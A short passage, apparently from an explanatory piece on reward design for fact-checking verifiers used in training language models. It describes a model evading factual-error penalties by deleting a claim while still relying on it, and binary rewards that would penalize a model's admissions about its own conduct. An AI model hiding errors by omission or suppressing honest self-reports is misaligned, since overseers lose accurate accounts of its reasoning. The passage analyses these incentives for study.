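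A model can still avoid both penalties, including the one for factual errors, by deleting the sentence. For example, it might drop Mozart's birth year from the chain but still rely on the wrong date. A reward for sufficiency discourages this by penalizing omissions, although it doesn't test whether the remaining statements are true.

How a reward treats unsupported sentences also matters here, because a verifier that has only encyclopedia passages can't confirm what the model admits about its own conduct. The reward that Li and Ng designed should give such an admission 0, but the two-valued reward that Nie and colleagues used would probably give it −1 whenever the answer was right. Training would then discourage the admission, much as Google's penalty did.
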